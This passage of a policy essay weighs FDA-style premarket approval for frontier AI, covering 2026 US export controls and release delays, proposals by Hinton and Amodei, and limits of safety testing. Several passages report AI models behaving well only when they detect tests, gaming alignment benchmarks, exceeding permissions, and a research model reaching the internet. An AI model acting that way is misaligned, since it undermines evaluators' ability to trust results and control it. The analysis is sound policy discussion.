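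Just Security, a law and policy publication, pointed out that the president could not have imposed licensing by this order anyway. He would have needed authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an existing law to apply export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to take both models off the market entirely until July 1. This was closer to a product recall than to premarket approval, because the public was already using Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it an arbitrary form of licensing applied after the fact, and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit military uses of its models. The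 two were in a dispute, but that does not show why the government acted. Adam Conner, a critic of the administration at the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Next, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 3, while the model was still awaiting general release, the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He said an agency requiring "a team of lawyers" before each release would slow progress, PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports. Five days later the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead, as Conner recounts in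 the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Later in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was also dictating which companies could get early access to new models. In the same report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

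### Was this licensing?

Observers with quite different politics concluded that the US had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval system, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

They are right about the effect, since two leading companies could not offer their best models to the public until officials were satisfied. The legal position is less clear, because no published rule made it unlawful to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to a request, two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic when the government used its powers. Two cases in one month are also weak evidence of how officials would treat the next company.

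The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether a participating company may share its models with foreign governments.

This secrecy is the biggest difference from the FDA. Görgen contrasts the NSA's classified tests with a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be challenged in court. He makes the FDA sound more open than it is. Stein and Dunlop note that it releases only a summary of the safety and effectiveness evidence after approving a product. But a drug company knows what it has to submit and who will decide. OpenAI faced the delay that Krishnan associated with an FDA for AI, but had no published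 standards it could follow to end it.

State laws require disclosure instead of approval. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents in California, and must do the same in New York and Illinois from January 2027. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains these requirements in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

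### Hinton's and Amodei's proposals

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, made a stronger version of the FDA comparison in a podcast released on October 6, 2026. He said AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. A drug company does about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, he said, and AI should face at least that kind of requirement. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported his remarks in *"Godfather of AI" Hinton Proposes FDA-Style Approval* (2026). According to another Chinese report, Huxiu's *Latest Hinton Interview* (2026), the idea had come up at a closed briefing for American senators. Hinton left the briefing slightly more hopeful, but he noted that the senators who chose to attend were already unusually concerned about AI. He guessed that there might be only a year or two before the situation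 became much worse.

Hinton would require approval before release, as Tutt proposed. ITHome adds that OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. This is a good argument for Hinton's proposal, because testing before release found the problem but no law would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model anyway. But his proposal would have done little about the research model that gained internet access in September.

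Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to step in earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, even if no customer had ever used the stronger model. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

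Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford the reviews more easily than a new competitor, and Stein and Dunlop accept that high compliance costs may benefit large companies. But the waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

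## How far does the comparison with drug approval hold?

Hinton's proposal assumes that a procedure built for medicines would also work for AI models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether the benefits of the FDA's system outweigh its drawbacks. The table summarises their comparison.

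| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule registered with the FDA | A model that developers and customers can keep modifying |
| Known firms | One company sponsors each application | The leading developers are well known, but the companies adapting their models are harder to track |
| Tests that measure the risks | Researchers know most of the likely harms and can estimate their rates | Researchers have no established indicators of catastrophic risk |
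| Visible testing | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Developers test in private and disclose inconsistently |
| Visible development and sale | Insurers pay only for recognised products | Computing providers could detect the largest training runs, but small ones might go unnoticed |

Regulation itself created some of the conditions in the middle column. Human trials are visible partly because companies must by law register a drug before testing it on people. So Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, not that such regulation is impossible.

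### A product that keeps changing

Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so a regulator can learn about it by combining the experiences of thousands of patients. AI models are less uniform because customers can fine-tune them (train them further on new examples) or connect them to software that lets them use tools and work through long tasks. Either can change how dangerous a model is, so a regulator may learn little about one version from an incident involving another.

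An agency would need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, as it would for updates to a self-driving car. Responsibility is also divided, because the company that deploys a model chooses many of the safeguards but often lacks the expertise and inside information to test the model properly.

Refusing approval would offer less protection with AI models than it does with drugs. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and does little harm, but someone could still steal a rejected model's file and run it. This is one reason to require permission before training, as Salvador proposed.

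The best reply is to approve applications instead of general models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recommends starting there, because a developer can't show that a product works until it has a purpose. The institute doubts that anyone could identify all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance, but it would at least require developers to document their models and training data, so that whoever evaluates an application knows what it is built on. It also suggests that, for general models, financial regulation might be a better guide than the FDA because it deals with risks to the whole banking system.

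This approach would restore the effectiveness test that the frontier licensing proposals largely dropped, though AI Now warns that for some products nobody has good methods for producing evidence of benefits. The institute also distinguishes a system's users from its subjects. With hiring software, the employer is the user and the applicant is the subject. An employer might be happy with a program that saves time but rejects good candidates, so customer satisfaction is poor evidence that the program works for everyone.

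I think that is the wrong place to stop, however, for anyone worried about catastrophe.

Approving specific uses of AI suits the products Tutt had in mind, such as hiring software and self-driving cars. It would do little about a criminal who uses a general model for hacking without seeking approval, or about the OpenAI research model that reached the internet before it had a specific use.

Drug approval also relies on people outside the FDA. Doctors decide whether an approved drug suits a particular patient, and insurers can refuse to pay for one they think useless. AI Now calls this a second line of defense, but nobody prescribes a chatbot. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes a profession with duties like those of doctors, in which engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products and would set and enforce their own standards. But these engineers would make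 the product, as a drug company's chemists do, so there would still be nobody to decide whether it suits a particular user.

### What a safety test can show

Liver damage is a common worry with new drugs, and researchers know how to detect it and estimate its rate. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the calculation used earlier for self-driving cars gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000.

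Carpenter and Ezell see two obstacles to doing the same for catastrophic harm from AI. One is Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. The other is that some of the possible events may be ones nobody has thought of. Developers look for dangers by red-teaming, or having testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but the testers mostly try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not assume a severe enough fall in house prices.

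A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The liver calculation assumes that later patients will react to the drug much as the trial's patients did, and a liver does not react differently because it is in a trial. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a million clean results would show that it very rarely misbehaves in tests, but not how often it misbehaves afterwards. More of the same tests would not help. Testers would need more realistic tests or other evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as intended, only show that training taught the model to game them.

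Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a developer can offer instead of a trial. Its section on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) argues from eight claims. One is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, though some of the supporting claims go only as far as "somewhat unlikely". A drug application would give measured rates instead of these phrases. Another claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, which Carpenter and Ezell doubt anyone can know. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

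METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

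The FDA requires a drug company to prove its case. An AI agency that applied the same standard would refuse a model that its own reviewers thought was probably safe. If it accepted their best guess instead, approval would mean much less than it does for a drug. An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also gets weaker as models become more capable.

Setting a threshold in advance would not settle the matter either. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

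METR also worked on Anthropic's terms. For the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Congress could give an agency the right to see such evidence, but the public might still have to take the agency's word for what was in it.

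The reply to this is that drug testing was once primitive too. The 1906 Act gave the government no veto over drugs, and as Carpenter and Ezell explain, the modern trial developed alongside the law over most of a century. Cancer researchers helped shape the system of trial phases. Regulators later learned to accept surrogate endpoints, such as the growth of a tumor, which researchers can measure sooner than deaths. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom AI Now cites, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, poor tests are a reason to start regulating, since companies may not develop better ones until they need them to enter the market.

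This is a good reply for harms that are limited and fairly frequent. The sulfanilamide disaster killed more than 100 people, and Congress could change the law afterward. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from, so regulators could not count on learning from the first one. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. The FDA's history supports investing in better tests now, but it gives no reason to expect them within a few years.

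### Delay, competition and capture

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that formal reviews would be too slow for products that companies update weekly or even daily. They say many assessments would be out of date before they were finished, and developers might move to other countries. The FDA's change control plans would address the delay for foreseeable updates, but not for a new model whose abilities surprise its developers.

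Thierer and Chilson also prefer existing agencies to a new one, because judging the risks of a policing tool requires different knowledge from judging those of a music program. This is a strong objection to an agency with authority over every algorithm, which Tutt sometimes proposed. It is a weaker objection to an agency that reviews only frontier models, because no existing regulator specialises in judging whether a general model will evade its developer's control.

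Their other worry is regulatory capture. Large companies would help write the first rules and could choose ones that smaller rivals and open-source developers struggle to afford. AI Now, which wants much stronger regulation, sees similar problems at the FDA, where regulatory hurdles reduce competition, officials move between the agency and the industry, and companies that pay its fees get regular reports on its budget. Since both supporters and opponents of regulation see this danger, anyone designing an agency should take it seriously.

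The evidence on the drawbacks of premarket approval comes mainly from medicine. Peltzman's estimate that new drugs fell 61% short of the expected number after 1962 suggests that these drawbacks can be large. Regulators could reduce them by approving products earlier and requiring further studies afterwards, but companies do not reliably finish those studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research by Moore and Furberg, who followed up the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further study, or 31%, and had submitted another eight for review. This shows that a regulator loses much of its leverage once a product is on sale, though not that the drugs were unsafe. An AI regulator might keep more leverage over models that run only on their developers' servers.

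Defenders of approval regulation say that its main cost, the extra testing it requires, is also its main benefit. Suppose a company would release a product once it was 80% sure the product was safe, but the regulator demands 95%. The company has to run more tests or give up. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the expense comes from these tests rather than from the regulator's decision, so hiring faster officials would save little. A drug company also has a reason to behave well after its first approval, because it earns more from new drugs than from old ones and will need the regulator's permission again. The same should be true of AI companies that depend on releasing new models.

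A higher bar for approval leads companies to test more, but it also makes them abandon some products, including good ones. Whether the extra testing is worth that loss depends on how much the tests reveal. An extra trial for liver damage reveals a lot, while an extra test of an AI model may take months and reveal almost nothing if the model can distinguish the test from ordinary use.

Approval need not replace lawsuits. Carpenter and Ezell note that the two coexist in many fields, and drug companies remain liable for harm after their products go on sale. Tutt suggested that developers might welcome a federal law that protected them from state lawsuits. Congress would have to be careful with such a law, because if approval brought immunity, companies would have less reason to look for dangers the agency had missed.

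### Who would control the agency?

Tutt answered the usual complaints about regulators by proposing an expert agency with some protection from politics. One of his models was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could dismiss only for a cause such as neglect of duty. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down that protection, but it did not fully overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. A supporter of Tutt's plan could therefore still have proposed a commission instead of a single director.

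Congress has now largely lost the option of protecting an AI agency's leaders from dismissal by the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided six to three on June 29, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president must be able to dismiss officers who exercise executive power, which includes making binding rules for private companies and enforcing them. An agency that decided whether a company could release a model would almost certainly exercise such power. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, but a new AI agency would have no such tradition.

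Congress could still limit the president's influence in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that needs votes from both parties. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. Under premarket approval, the effect of these measures would depend on what happens when the agency fails to act. A deadlocked commission would keep every new model off the market if models needed explicit permission, but would let every one through if permission became automatic after 60 days without a decision, as it did for drugs under the 1938 Act.

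The *Slaughter* ruling weakens Tutt's own design more than it weakens the comparison with the FDA, because the FDA never had this kind of independence. It belongs to a cabinet department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Its protection from politics comes more from career scientists, established procedures and the courts. The ruling may eventually affect the scientists too, because it leaves questions about job protections for lower officials unresolved, according to the Congressional Research Service.

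Procedures therefore matter more than they did when Tutt wrote. The Cato Institute argued this in 2026, after the government's informal vetting had delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cato opposes licensing and still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, because it expects capture and political favoritism. But it thinks the informal system is worse, because companies do not know what would make a model safe enough to release and have no clear way to appeal. Under a law passed by Congress, officials would have to give public reasons and stay within defined powers. Cato also believes that the FDA can delay drugs for political reasons. A statute would not prevent that kind of abuse, but it would make the abuse easier to challenge.

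Others would move the work outside government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favors independent standards and audits over a regulator controlled by the White House. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Such a body could pay well enough to hire experts. But the president can probably now dismiss the commissioners who supervise FINRA, and an industry-funded regulator would revive the worry about capture.

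Any of these systems might also face a First Amendment challenge. Thierer and Chilson argue that "algorithms are speech", and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. AI Now treats the question as unresolved and suggests that a rule about selling AI products might be easier to defend in court than one about marketing them.
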